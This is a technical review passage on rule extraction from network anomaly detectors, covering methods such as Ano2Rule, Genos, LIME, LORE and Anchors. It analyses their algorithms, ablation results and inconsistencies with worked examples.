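Li and colleagues got the best results with a maximum tree depth of 15. A tree that deep can have up to 32,768 leaves, far more than the few services that motivated the division.

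Each path from the tree's root to a leaf can be read as a rule, such as "packet size above 550 and duration at most 20". Every possible input ends up in some leaf, so an allowlist made only of these rules would accept everything. Li and colleagues therefore run a boundary search inside each leaf's region and add the limits they find to its rule.

In *Dissect Black Box* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues presented a successor called the Segmentation Clustering Decision Tree. It uses the same gain formula, but they define p in the text as the share of flows in one of the detector's output categories. Under that definition, if the detector accepts all the training data, p would be 1 at every node and the original problem would return. However, their diagram labels the index "Gini based on scores", so they probably still use the scores.

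The clearer change is to the second stopping condition. The new tree stops when the variance of the scores at a node is below ε, so it is less sensitive to stray flows. Suppose 999 flows score 0.9 and one scores 0.5. The largest difference is 0.4, so with ε = 0.01 the older tree keeps splitting. The variance is only about 0.00016, so the newer tree stops. This avoids creating a region for one odd flow, but it can also hide a rare service. If ten of the 1,000 flows scored 0.5, the variance would be about 0.0016 and the newer tree would still stop. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the boundary search with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the boundary.

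### Whether similar scores identify a cluster

Li and colleagues justify the tree by arguing that two flows from the same cluster must have nearly equal scores. They treat the score as the probability density of normal traffic and write it as a weighted sum over the clusters:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

If the clusters are far apart, a flow in cluster k has almost no chance of belonging to any other cluster, so every other term is close to zero and P(x) ≈ wₖPₖ(x). The paper concludes from this that the scores of any two flows in cluster k differ by less than ε.

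The approximation is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because Pₖ(x) still depends on where in the cluster the flow lies. In a single bell curve, the density two standard deviations from the centre is about 14% of the density at the centre, and at three standard deviations it is about 1%. The differences grow with the number of features. With 20 independent, bell-shaped features, a flow one standard deviation from the centre on each has about 1/22,000 of the central density. The claim would be true if the clusters had a flat density, or if ε were so large that the condition hardly restricted anything. *Ano2Rule* gives the same argument, with the same gap, in running text instead of as a numbered proposition.

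As a result, the tree can split one service into several regions, such as a centre and two tails. This does not necessarily reduce fidelity and may even improve it, since the tails are closest to the decision boundary. But it would mislead an analyst who assumed that each rule describes a different kind of traffic.

The second stopping condition also depends on the converse, that flows with similar scores belong to the same cluster. Zhang and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, saying that such flows probably share operating conditions. It fails whenever two distant clusters have equal scores. If all web flows and all database flows score 0.8, the tree stops at the root and returns a single region, which the division was supposed to avoid.

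The same thing can happen when scores vary within each cluster. Suppose one service has flows of 80, 100 and 120 bytes, another has flows of 980, 1,000 and 1,020 bytes, and the scores in each are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. A cut at 550 bytes would separate the services, but it has no gain because the mean score is 0.63 on both sides. The tree might instead cut off the flow at 80 bytes, then the one at 100, and then cut between 980 and 1,000. This leaves the flows at 120 and 980 bytes in the same leaf, which the tree doesn't split because their scores are equal. The smallest box around them spans the gap between the services. In the published algorithm, the boundary search only enlarges such boxes, so it cannot remove the gap from them.

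Exact ties like these are unlikely in real traffic, and with 80 features the tree has many other chances to separate two services. Near-ties are more plausible, especially in a node that contains only the edges of several clusters. An analyst can check for the problem by querying the detector at random points inside each leaf's box, and can divide the leaf again if the detector flags many of them. In the example, one query at 550 bytes would probably be enough.

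The division can still be useful even if its justification is wrong. A tree's leaves never overlap, so the total number of disagreements between rules and detector is the sum of the disagreements in each leaf, whatever the leaves contain. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for clusters that barely overlap. For high fidelity, the division only has to produce regions where limits on single features fit the boundary well. The regions don't have to correspond to types of traffic such as web or email, though an analyst could check whether they do by looking at which services the flows in each leaf use.

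The L-STAIR method, from *Outlier Summarization via Human Interpretable Rules* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is designed to summarise the results of outlier detection in simpler rules. It divides the data and learns a set of rules for each part at the same time, instead of fixing the regions before learning the rules.

### How much the division contributes

Li and colleagues measured each step's contribution by removing or replacing one component at a time (an ablation). They used CIC-IDS2017 and TON-IoT, a data set of traffic from internet-connected devices.

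| Division | Limits in each region | Fidelity, CIC-IDS2017 | Fidelity, TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Clustering Tree | Boundary search | 0.9856 | 0.9840 |
| k-means, k = 10 | Boundary search | 0.9731 | 0.9802 |
| k-means, k = 5 | Boundary search | 0.9735 | 0.9793 |
| None | Boundary search | 0.9735 | 0.9784 |
| Interior Clustering Tree | Plain boxes | 0.9652 | 0.0647 |

The tree raised fidelity by 1.2 percentage points on CIC-IDS2017 and by 0.6 points on TON-IoT. Disagreements with the detector fell by about 46% on the first data set, from 265 to 144 per 10,000 flows, and by about 26% on the second, from 216 to 160.

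In *Ano2Rule*, Li and colleagues call these improvements significant, but they report no statistical test or spread over repeated runs. In another experiment, they added random noise to the training data of a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic type of autoencoder, and fidelity was 0.9675 with 5% noise and 0.9881 with 10%. More noise should not improve the rules, so differences of about two percentage points may be due to chance, and the tree's gain is smaller than that. They also don't say which detector they used in the ablation, and its result of 0.9856 matches none of the main CIC-IDS2017 results for the four detectors, which range from 0.9275 to 1.00.

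A test of the constant ε also suggests that fine divisions matter little. A larger ε makes the tree stop earlier, so it produces the same number of regions or fewer. Raising ε from 10 to 150 left fidelity almost unchanged, at 0.9996 and 0.9998. The scores in that test were presumably on a scale much wider than 0 to 1, because otherwise even the smallest ε would have stopped the tree at its root.

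The k-means results are the most direct evidence on whether clusters matter. Dividing the traffic into ten clusters by distance did no better than leaving it undivided on CIC-IDS2017 and added about 0.2 points on TON-IoT. If the main obstacle were a few well-separated services, k-means should have helped more. The tree's small advantage may come mostly from splitting the data where the score changes, as a regression tree does, rather than from finding services.

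Li and colleagues prefer the tree to k-means partly because k-means clusters are hard to express as limits on single features. The border between two clusters runs halfway between their centres and is usually slanted relative to the feature axes. This is a problem if the final rule has to state which cluster an input belongs to. An extractor could omit that condition and keep only the box around each cluster, as Barbado and colleagues do, but the boxes might then overlap.

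The last row of the table gives the results without the boundary search. On CIC-IDS2017, plain boxes in the tree's regions reached 0.9652, close to the 0.9735 of the boundary search without division, so either step alone gave most of the fidelity. On TON-IoT, plain boxes failed almost completely. They probably accepted nearly every flow, since rules that accepted every flow scored 0.0674 against the isolation forest in the main results for that data set. This is hard to reconcile with the boundary search as published. If the search only enlarges the boxes, it could not have made such permissive rules stricter and raised their fidelity to 0.9840. The code is public, so other researchers can check whether it differs from the description.

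The ablation also lacks a test of a single plain box with neither step, which would show what the division achieves by itself. Zhang and colleagues' ablation doesn't fill this gap because it removes only the boundary step and always keeps the tree. The evidence so far supports the division as a modest improvement to a boundary search that already works well without it.

That improvement requires more queries because the boundary search runs separately in every leaf and for every feature. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs about 100 times as many queries as one with 10, if the other settings are the same.

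## Extending a box around each region to the decision boundary

The smallest box around a region's accepted flows ends at the most extreme of those flows, but the detector may accept flows well beyond it. Li and colleagues designed a boundary search, Compositional Boundary Exploration, that starts from this box and moves outwards until it finds inputs that the detector flags.

### The search step by step

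The search handles one region at a time and, within each region, one feature at a time.

1. **Box.** Take the region's flows that the detector accepts and record the smallest and largest value of each feature. With d features, the box has 2d faces.
2. **Starting points.** Place Nₑ points at random on a face. The feature under study stays at its smallest or largest value, and the others vary within the box.
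3. **Random points outside.** Around each starting point, draw Nₛ points from a bell curve, keeping only points beyond the face. The other features can move in either direction.
4. **Selection.** Query the detector at all Nₑ × Nₛ points and keep the Nₑ points with the lowest scores, which are the least normal.
5. **Step.** Use each selected point to estimate how the score changes, then calculate a new starting point.
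6. **Repeat** from step 3 until the detector flags one of the random points or the search reaches a maximum number of rounds.

For a starting point e and a selected point ê, the calculation in step 5 for feature i is

slope = (f(e) − f(ê)) / (eᵢ − êᵢ)

next eᵢ = (eᵢ + êᵢ)/2 − η × sign(slope)

The sign is +1 or −1, and η sets the length of the step. If the score falls as the feature grows, the slope is negative, so the formula adds η and the search moves further out. Li and colleagues adapted this step from the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a way of fooling a neural network with small changes to its input. That method requires the network's internal gradients, but Li and colleagues use the difference between two scores instead.

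Suppose a region's mean packet sizes run from 400 to 900 bytes, the threshold φ is 0.20 and the step η is 40 bytes. This example follows a single point to keep it short.

| Round | Starting point (bytes) | Score | Selected point (bytes) | Score | Next starting point (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.40 | 930 | 0.34 | 915 + 40 = 955 |
| 2 | 955 | 0.29 | 985 | 0.23 | 970 + 40 = 1,010 |
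| 3 | 1,010 | 0.18 | 1,040 | 0.12 | none, because the detector flags 1,040 |

The rule's new limit is 1,040 bytes, although the score reaches 0.20 at 1,000. The search records the first flagged point it selects and doesn't refine it. Five bisection queries between 985 and 1,040 would locate the boundary to within two bytes.

Longer steps tend to overshoot the boundary more, but Li and colleagues got higher fidelity with longer steps and with wider sampling around the starting points. This is probably because few of their test flows were close to the boundary, so overshooting rarely changed a label.

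The formula uses only the sign of the slope, so the step is the same length whether the score drops steeply or slightly. It also uses the same η for every feature. A step of 40 is small for packet size in bytes but very large for the time between packets in seconds, so the features need a common scale before the search begins.

As published, the sampling spread has a similar problem, because its size relative to the box depends on the unit of measurement. The 2023 paper multiplies the width of the box by a constant ρ and puts the result in a covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are squared spreads. If ρ is 0.1 and the box is 1,000 bytes wide, the spread is 10 bytes, or 1% of the width. If the same box is measured in kilobytes, the spread is 32% of the width. In *Ano2Rule*, Li and colleagues call the matrix a "sampling matrix" instead, so they may have meant the entries to be the spreads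 themselves.

### Features that do not seem to affect the score

If the search reaches its last round without finding a flagged point, it compares the score at the last random point with the score at the original starting points. If the difference is below a small constant δ, it treats the feature as irrelevant in this region and sets no limit on it. Otherwise, it sets a limit at the last random point, as if the detector had flagged it. This limit marks where the search ran out of rounds, but a reader of the rule cannot distinguish it from a limit at the decision boundary.

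A rule that leaves out a limit can describe the detector accurately. An isolation forest makes all its cuts within the range of its training data, so raising a feature's value that is already above the training maximum cannot change the score. If the forest accepts a flow at that point, it accepts the same flow with any larger value of that feature. With other detectors, the score might stay flat through the last round of the search and drop beyond it. The right δ depends on the scale of the detector's scores. In Li and colleagues' test, varying δ from 0.001 to 0.1 barely changed fidelity.

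### The number of queries

With 100 regions, 80 features, 8 starting points and 10 random points around each, the search needs

100 × 80 × 8 × 10 = 640,000 queries per round.

Searching both faces of every feature doubles this. Li and colleagues recommend six to eight starting points, but they tested 50 to 350 random points around each, not 10. With 50, a round takes 3.2 million queries. Using more made no useful difference in their test: fidelity was 0.9996 with 50 points and 0.9995 with 350. The total also depends on the number of rounds, which is unclear because the settings they list for the maximum run from 0.01 to 0.5 and so cannot be counts.

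Extraction takes a manageable amount of time if the analyst runs the detector locally. With 80 features, it took about 31 milliseconds per training flow, or roughly two minutes for the 4,000 flows in the test. A remote detector that answers 100 queries a second would need almost two hours for one round of 640,000 queries.

Like TREPAN, the search draws each feature's value separately, so many of its queries describe flows that cannot exist. For example, if the smallest packet in a region's flows ranges from 40 to 600 bytes and the mean packet size from 50 to 900, about a third of random combinations have a smallest packet larger than the mean. If the detector flags these combinations, the search may stop early and set a limit unrelated to real traffic.

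### How the starting point changes the result

A detector with two features shows how much the box depends on where the search starts. Suppose the detector accepts every point within a distance of 1 of the origin, so its normal region is a disk. The region's data fill the square from −0.7 to 0.7 on both features, which just fits inside the disk. For now, assume the search sets both an upper and a lower limit on each feature.

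Near a corner of the square, the second feature is about 0.7, so a search outwards along the first feature leaves the disk at √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. From the middle of a side, where the second feature is 0, the search leaves the disk at 1.

| Limits on each feature | Share of the disk covered | Share of the square that the detector flags | Mismatched area, relative to the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
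| ±0.70 (original box) | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| ±0.71 (search from near the corners) | 65% | almost 0% | 35% |
| ±0.89 (smallest mismatch) | 92% | 10% | 18% |
| ±1.00 (search from the middle of each face) | 100% | 21% | 27% |

Searching from the corners hardly improves on the original box, and a third of the normal region remains outside the rule. Searching from the middle of each face covers the whole disk, but the corners of the new square then include areas that the detector flags. The square with the smallest mismatch lies between these two, and to find it the search would have to start about two-thirds of the way from the middle of a face to a corner.

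If scores fall with distance from the centre, the selection step tends to pick random points near the corners because they score lowest, and the search stops as soon as the detector flags one of them. Among eight random starting points on a face, the one nearest a corner has a second feature of about 0.62 on average, and at that value the boundary is at 0.78. Overshooting pushes the limit outwards again, so the final result depends partly on the step length.

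Real clusters rarely fill a square. If the data fill a disk of radius 0.9 instead, the smallest box around them runs from −0.9 to 0.9 in each feature, and its corners already lie outside the normal region. The detector flags about 10% of the box and about half of each face. A search that starts on a flagged part of a face is likely to stop in its first round and leave the limit close to its original value. The flagged corners stay in the rule, and with more features they can make up much more of the box.

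### What the search leaves unchecked

The search samples points only beyond the faces of the box, so it misses any flagged pocket inside, and that pocket becomes part of the rule. Random queries inside the finished boxes, already useful for finding gaps between services, would also reveal the larger pockets with relatively few extra queries. Running 1,000 queries in each of 100 regions would add 100,000, less than a sixth of the number in one round of the search.

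Moving one feature at a time creates a related problem, because the search never tests the new limits together. In the disk example, the detector accepts (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.95), so a limit of 1 on each feature looks right. But the combined rule also accepts (0.95, 0.95), which is outside the disk, 1.34 from the centre. Li and colleagues acknowledge that axis-aligned rules may fit an extremely irregular boundary badly, and hope that dividing the data first makes this less likely.

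The disk example also assumed both a lower and an upper limit on each feature, but the published algorithm records only one limit per feature. In the printed examples, one rule requires a duration above 12.61 seconds, and another requires more than 120 packets in a connection. Neither has an upper limit, so a week-long connection would satisfy the first condition, and a connection with a million packets would satisfy the second. In the disk example, upper limits of 1 on both features, with no lower limits, would accept the point (−50, −50).

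The printed examples list only the limits that a particular attack violated, so the full rules may contain others. The tree that created the regions also adds some limits, but a tree with a maximum depth of 15 can add at most 15, and 80 features have 160 possible limits, a lower and an upper one for each. In *Ano2Rule*, Li and colleagues calculate explanations from both limits on every feature, which suggests that they intended the rules to have both.

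### Whether the published rule fits the published result

After searching every feature, Li and colleagues combine the box with the new limits c₁, c₂, …, c_d:

boundary rule = box OR (c₁ AND c₂ AND … AND c_d)

They then join this with the tree's limits for the region. Every new limit lies outside the box, so any flow inside the box satisfies all of them. The "box OR" part is therefore redundant, and the rule is equivalent to the new limits alone. In the packet-size example, "between 400 and 900 bytes, or at most 1,040" means the same as "at most 1,040". The lower limit of 400 no longer applies, so the rule accepts a mean packet size of 50 bytes.

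This rule can accept more than the box but never less, which conflicts with the ablation on TON-IoT, where the search raised fidelity from 0.0647 for plain boxes to 0.9840. Enlarging a box only changes labels from flagged to normal. This can correct a mismatch only on inputs that the detector accepts, so

fidelity with the search ≤ 0.0647 + the share of inputs that the detector accepts.

For fidelity to reach 0.9840, the detector would have to accept about 92% of the test flows. But attacks make up 74% of TON-IoT, and all four detectors separate them from normal traffic very well. If a detector accepted every normal flow and flagged every attack, fidelity could rise to at most about 0.32. For the isolation forest, the maximum is even lower, about 0.13. In the main TON-IoT results, a rule set that accepted every flow agreed with the forest on 6.74% of them, so the forest must have accepted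 only that share.

The published rule and the published result therefore cannot both be right, unless the ablation used very different test data. Changing OR to AND would not resolve the conflict. The new limits lie outside the box, so "box AND limits" is the same as the original box, and fidelity would stay at 0.0647.

The code may produce stricter rules than the paper describes. When Li and colleagues applied Barbado and colleagues' method to the one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest, its boxes caught none of the attacks in TON-IoT, so plain boxes may really have failed on that dataset. If so, the search must have moved some limits inwards to reach 0.9840.

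Alternatively, the box-only test may have had its labels swapped. Its true fidelity would then be 1 − 0.0647 = 0.9353, which is plausible for boxes that are slightly too small. Enlarging them could raise fidelity to 0.9840 if the detector accepted at least 4.9% of the test flows, which is compatible with the isolation forest's 6.74%. Anyone with the public code could test both explanations by comparing one region's original box with its final limits.

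Li and colleagues repeat both the rule and the result in *Ano2Rule*. Until someone resolves the conflict, the ablation on CIC-IDS2017 is better evidence of what the search contributes. In that ablation, adding the search to the tree's boxes cut disagreements with the detector from 348 to 144 per 10,000 flows.

### Gaussian Boundary Delineation

Zhang and colleagues replace this search with Gaussian Boundary Delineation, which is built on a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from known values, giving the most weight to nearby points. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the known points.

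Here the known values are the detector's labels, with 1 for accepted and 0 for flagged. The predicted label at a new point x* is

μ(x*) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

The list y contains the known labels, k contains the similarity between x* and each known point, and K contains the similarities among the known points. The term σₙ²I, a multiple of the identity matrix, allows for noise in the labels. The similarity between two points is

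k(x, x*) = σ² × exp(−‖x − x*‖² / 2l²)

where σ² sets the overall scale and l is a length that controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Zhang and colleagues count a point as normal if its predicted label is above a chosen value θ and its uncertainty is low.

To turn this into a rule, the paper gives an interval from the smallest μ − σ² among the region's data to the largest μ + σ² among extra points sampled around the data, where μ is the predicted label and σ² is its uncertainty. Both ends are therefore on the scale of the label, so the formula might produce an interval from 0.93 to 1.04, which is meaningless as a limit on packet size in bytes. The main text says the limits on each feature come from the model's output but doesn't explain how.

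The algorithm in their appendix fills part of the gap. For each region and each feature, it does the following:

1. fit a Gaussian process to the region's values of that feature and their labels;
2. create extra values that extend beyond the data;
3. predict a label and an uncertainty for each value;
4. find the longest interval of values that meets the criteria for normality, and use its ends as the lower and upper limits.

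This produces lower and upper limits on features. For example, one rule requires the longest gap between packets to be above 0.949 and at most 7.278. Each rule keeps only the longest interval for a feature, so if the detector accepts two separate ranges, the rule loses the shorter one.

The larger problem is that the algorithm, as printed, predicts labels for the extra values from the training data instead of querying the detector. In most regions, the detector accepts all or nearly all of that data. With the formula above, predictions fall towards 0 far from the data, whatever labels the detector would give there. Suppose the only known flow has a packet size of 100 bytes and a label of 1, there is no noise, and θ is 0.5. The predicted label falls below 0.5 at a distance of 1.18 × l, so the upper limit is about 124 bytes if l is 20 bytes and about 218 if l is 100 bytes. The detector is the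 same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of l and not from the decision boundary.

Some software keeps the prediction from falling towards 0 by subtracting the average label first. If all the labels are 1, the prediction then stays at 1 everywhere, and only the uncertainty criterion limits the rule. That criterion also depends on distance from the data, not on the detector's behaviour.

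The method saves queries because it needs only the detector's scores for the existing flows, but it requires more computation. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of flows, so doubling a region from 1,000 flows to 2,000 makes this step eight times slower. Zhang and colleagues consider this manageable because each Gaussian process covers only one region.

In their ablation, adding the boundary step improved the results for both detectors they tested.

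| Detector | Boundary step | Attacks flagged | Normal flows flagged | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | no | 81.22% | 0.35% | 0.8428 |
| Autoencoder | yes | 93.56% | 0.63% | 0.9431 |
| Variational autoencoder | no | 94.22% | 0.35% | 0.9280 |
| Variational autoencoder | yes | 99.79% | 1.00% | 0.9978 |

With the boundary step, the rules flagged more attacks and more normal flows, so they became stricter. A step that only enlarged boxes would have made the rules flag fewer of both. The gain for the autoencoder is large, but the table doesn't show whether it came from a better estimate of the boundary or just from tighter limits. A comparison with boxes shrunk or enlarged by a fixed percentage would help separate these two explanations.

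The result for the variational autoencoder is harder to interpret. Its fidelity here is 0.9978, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.9453 for the same type of detector on CIC-IDS2017 in their main results. The autoencoder's 0.9431 does match the main results. The published rules also seem to involve a step, missing from the algorithm, that removes most of the features. The algorithm looks for an interval on each of CIC-IDS2017's 80 features, but the rules for the autoencoder average fewer than five conditions each.

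Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with the earlier boundary search from 2023. On CIC-IDS2017, they report lower fidelity than the 2023 search achieved for three of the four detector types. The two teams trained their detectors separately and split the data differently, so this is weak evidence that the older search is better. But it gives no reason to prefer the newer method for fidelity alone.

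### Running the rules on a network switch

Genos, a system for network switches by Li and colleagues, uses essentially the same boundary search and gives the same "box OR new limits" rule. Its main additions address false alarms and the constraints of switch hardware.

The switch looks up each flow in a table that stores each rule's permitted range for each feature. This works only if the switch can calculate the features, and its chips cannot divide, which they would need to do to calculate a mean or a variance. Li and colleagues avoid division by rearranging the comparisons. For a flow with M packets, a total size of LS and a sum of squared packet sizes of SS, a limit v becomes:

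- for the mean, LS ≤ M × v instead of LS/M ≤ v;
- for the variance, M × SS − LS² ≤ M² × v instead of SS/M − (LS/M)² ≤ v.

For example, a mean packet size of at most 100 bytes in a flow of eight packets is the same as a total of at most 800 bytes. Genos calculates the right-hand sides in advance for every possible number of packets and stores them in the table, so the switch doesn't have to calculate them.

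The number of packets needs a maximum, m. The switch checks a flow when the flow reaches m packets or when the gap between packets exceeds a set time. One published rule requires more than 116 packets, so a flow can satisfy it only if m is at least 117. Each limit on a mean or variance then needs more than 100 stored values.

Li and colleagues tested Genos with the same four types of detector and reported a fidelity of 97.79% and a detection accuracy of 98.80%. On TON-IoT, fewer than 30 rules were enough to describe each detector. With 29 regions, 30 features and the same numbers of points as in the earlier calculation, one round of the search would take about 70,000 queries instead of 640,000.

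Processing took about 0.74 microseconds on the switch. The system used 16.9% of the ordinary memory and 0.3% of the specialised matching memory, but 52.1% of the arithmetic units. Most of the arithmetic went into calculating the flow features, so the rules take little computation to run.

The rules caught every attack in the TON-IoT test and accepted about 98.1% of normal flows on average. At that rate, a network with a million normal flows a day would produce about 19,000 false alarms daily. Genos therefore lets operators correct the rules without retraining the detector or extracting all the rules again.

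When an operator reports false alarms, Genos finds the region each flow belongs to. If the region has an ordinary rule, Genos groups the flows by which limits they violated and in which direction. One group might contain flows whose packets are too large and durations too short. Genos then runs the boundary search for each group and adds the result as a new rule. In Li and colleagues' tests, the false alarm rate fell as they included more of these flows, while the share of attacks caught stayed steady. The corrections also changed fewer rules than retraining the detector and extracting a new tree with Trustee.

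Genos corrects false alarms differently in regions where the detector flagged all the training flows. It treats such a region as anomalous from the start, so the search has no accepted area to extend. Instead, Genos draws a plain box around the false alarms and exempts that box from the region's rule. The switch then accepts flows that the original detector would flag. This reduces false alarms but lowers fidelity, so an analyst who wants to study the detector should keep a copy of the uncorrected rules.

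## Rules that explain a single decision

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know the reason for it, and a rule set with hundreds of limits does not give that directly. A local method finds a reason by querying the detector on inputs near the flagged flow and fitting a small model to its outputs. An operator who already has a global rule set can instead look up which limits the flow breaks, without new queries.

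### Sampling around the input or around the boundary

LIME, a widely used local method, draws points from a bell curve fitted to the data, scores them with the black-box model, and gives the most weight to points near the input. It then fits a linear model to the weighted points and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) object that LIME samples points from the whole input space, so features that matter everywhere can hide features that matter only near the input. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents and used LIME to explain three of its predictions. The three fitted lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

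Sampling tightly around the input can fail too. Suppose a flood attack has a mean packet size of 57 bytes and the detector flags everything below about 100. It would flag every point between 50 and 65 bytes, so a surrogate would have nothing to learn from. Laugel and colleagues therefore look for the boundary first:

1. Draw points in a sphere around the input, and enlarge the sphere until the model gives one of them a different label.
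2. Draw new points uniformly from a sphere centred on that point.
3. Label the new points with the model and fit a linear surrogate to them.

To test this, they sampled new points close to each explained input and checked how well the surrogate predicted the model's labels there. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Data set | LIME | LIME with narrower weighting | Sampling at the boundary |
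|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Laugel and colleagues report a gain of 0.08 to 0.18 over both versions of LIME, but that range is correct only for the default version. The gain over the version with narrower weighting is 0.01 to 0.15. It is still substantial on the four real data sets, though every model tested was a random forest.

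The first step is harder for an alarm from an anomaly detector. The sphere has to grow until a random point lands in the normal region, which takes up a tiny fraction of the space when there are many features. An analyst with some normal traffic can instead pick an accepted flow similar to the flagged one and bisect the line between them. This finds a boundary crossing in about ten queries, though it may not be the nearest one.

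### LORE: a local tree and rules for reversing the decision

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, fit a decision tree to the local points instead of a line. Their method, LORE, creates about 1,000 artificial inputs with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through repeated selection and random change. Half of the inputs should get the same label as the input x, and half the opposite label. The algorithm runs once for each half:

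1. Start with 500 copies of x.
2. Select the candidates with the highest fitness.
3. Swap feature values between pairs of candidates, with probability 0.5.
4. Change some candidates, with probability 0.2, by replacing feature values with random draws from the data.
5. Query the model, recalculate the fitness and return to step 2, for 10 generations in all.

The fitness of a candidate z is

fitness(z) = match(z) + (1 − d(x, z)) − copy(z)

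where match(z) is 1 if z has the label that this half needs, d(x, z) is the distance from x on a scale from 0 to 1, and copy(z) is 1 if z is identical to x. In the half that needs the opposite label, a candidate at distance 0.4 with that label has a fitness of 1.6. A candidate at distance 0.1 with the wrong label has only 0.9. Crossing the boundary therefore counts most, and among the candidates that have crossed it, the closest to x do best. They gather just beyond the nearest part of the boundary.

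LORE then fits a tree to the labelled candidates. The path x follows through the tree is the rule for the decision. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 who is refused a loan. The rule is "if age ≤ 25, job = clerk and income ≤ 900, then refuse".

Paths that end in the opposite label are called counterfactual rules, and they show how to reverse the decision. LORE counts the conditions that x fails on each of these paths and keeps the paths with the fewest. In the example, two of the four "grant" paths require one change, either an income above 900 or a different job, and the other two require two changes. The count ignores the size of a change, so a path requiring an income above 90,000 would rank equally with one requiring an income above 900.

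Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, reoffending and credit, with support vector machines, random forests and neural networks as the black boxes. The local tree gave the explained input the same label as the black box in 96.2% of cases. In a separate comparison with LIME on this measure, LORE did better in six of the nine pairings of data set and model. The tree also agreed closely with the black box on the artificial inputs, with an F1 score of 0.993, but it had learned from those same inputs.

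The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues changed each input just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule, the black box returned the label the tree predicted only 58.8% of the time. With the best of four simpler ways to generate the points, the figure was 50.1%. One likely cause is the gap between the two halves of the population. In the flood example, the flagged candidates are near 57 bytes and the accepted ones start at about 100, so a tree that cuts halfway between them sets its limit near 79. A flow of 80 bytes would satisfy the tree's rule for acceptance, but the detector would still flag it. An analyst can catch this by running the proposed input through the detector and, if the label has not changed, moving the input further until it does.

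LORE suits one-class detectors in that it creates its own inputs on both sides of the boundary, but its fitness function does not reward progress towards the boundary. If a flagged flow x has three abnormal features, correcting one of them produces a flow that is still flagged but further from x, so its fitness is lower. If the detector returns scores, an easy remedy is to add the score to the fitness when searching for accepted inputs.

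The random changes can also produce impossible flows. For images, *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) moves LORE's search into an autoencoder's compressed representation and uses a second network to reject unrealistic candidates. The resulting rules refer to compressed features that nobody can read, so the method shows users example images instead. A similar filter could reject impossible flows while keeping the rules in terms of packet sizes and durations.

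### Anchors: conditions that are enough for the decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, search for a short rule that almost settles the model's label, whatever values the other features take. Every candidate rule A holds for the input x and predicts the label that x received. It is an anchor if

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 in their experiments. The probability 1 − δ allows for the limited number of queries behind each estimate of precision. The precision itself depends on how the method draws its random inputs. For tabular data, it fixes the features in A and takes the rest of the row from one real record, which preserves the dependencies among those remaining features.

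The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To avoid wasting queries on bad candidates, it treats the choice of each condition as a multi-armed bandit problem. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision and repeatedly tests two candidates, the one with the highest estimated precision and whichever of the others has the highest upper limit.

Suppose three candidates have the following made-up intervals.

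| Candidate condition | Estimated precision | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very short gaps between packets | 93% | 84–99% |
| Small packets | 90% | 78–97% |
| Short duration | 40% | 27–54% |

The next queries test the first two candidates and continue until the rival's upper limit is at most 10 percentage points above the leader's lower limit, the tolerance Ribeiro and colleagues chose. The gap is now 13 points (97 − 84), so the method needs more queries. If the intervals narrow to 88–98% for the leader and 82–95% for the rival, the gap is 7 points and the method selects the leader. The leader's interval still includes 95%, so the method keeps testing it until the whole interval is above or below 95%. If it is below, the search adds another condition to the rule.

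Many rules can pass this test. The most specific one repeats every feature value of x and applies to almost nothing else. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore prefer the anchor that covers the most random inputs. Their search keeps ten candidate rules at each stage instead of one, so a poor early choice does less harm. Adding a condition cannot raise coverage, so the search also drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far.

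They tested anchors on three tabular data sets with three types of model. On new inputs, the anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7%, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for LIME explanations that a simulated user applied to every input. But the anchors had low coverage, with an average anchor applying to between 1.1% and 28.6% of inputs.

In a study with 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, participants predicted a model's output on new inputs or answered "I don't know". On income data, precision, the share of predictions that were right, was 100% for participants who had seen one anchor and 68.3% for those who had seen one LIME explanation. But the anchor group made predictions for fewer inputs, 43.1% compared with 89.2%. On data about reoffending, precision was about 98% with either method. After a second explanation on the income data, precision was slightly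 higher with LIME, at 89.9% compared with 87.4%.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that anchors become long and narrow near the decision boundary. For one person in the income data, whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor needed nine of the twelve features. Such a rule shows that the decision was close but provides little other information.

Anchors are also sensitive to random sampling. Guidotti and colleagues explained the same inputs ten times and measured how much the sets of features in the rules overlapped, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. For support vector machines on the credit data, the overlap was 0.32 for Anchors and 0.82 for LORE. On the reoffending data, the overlap was almost equal, at 0.70 for Anchors and 0.71 for LORE.

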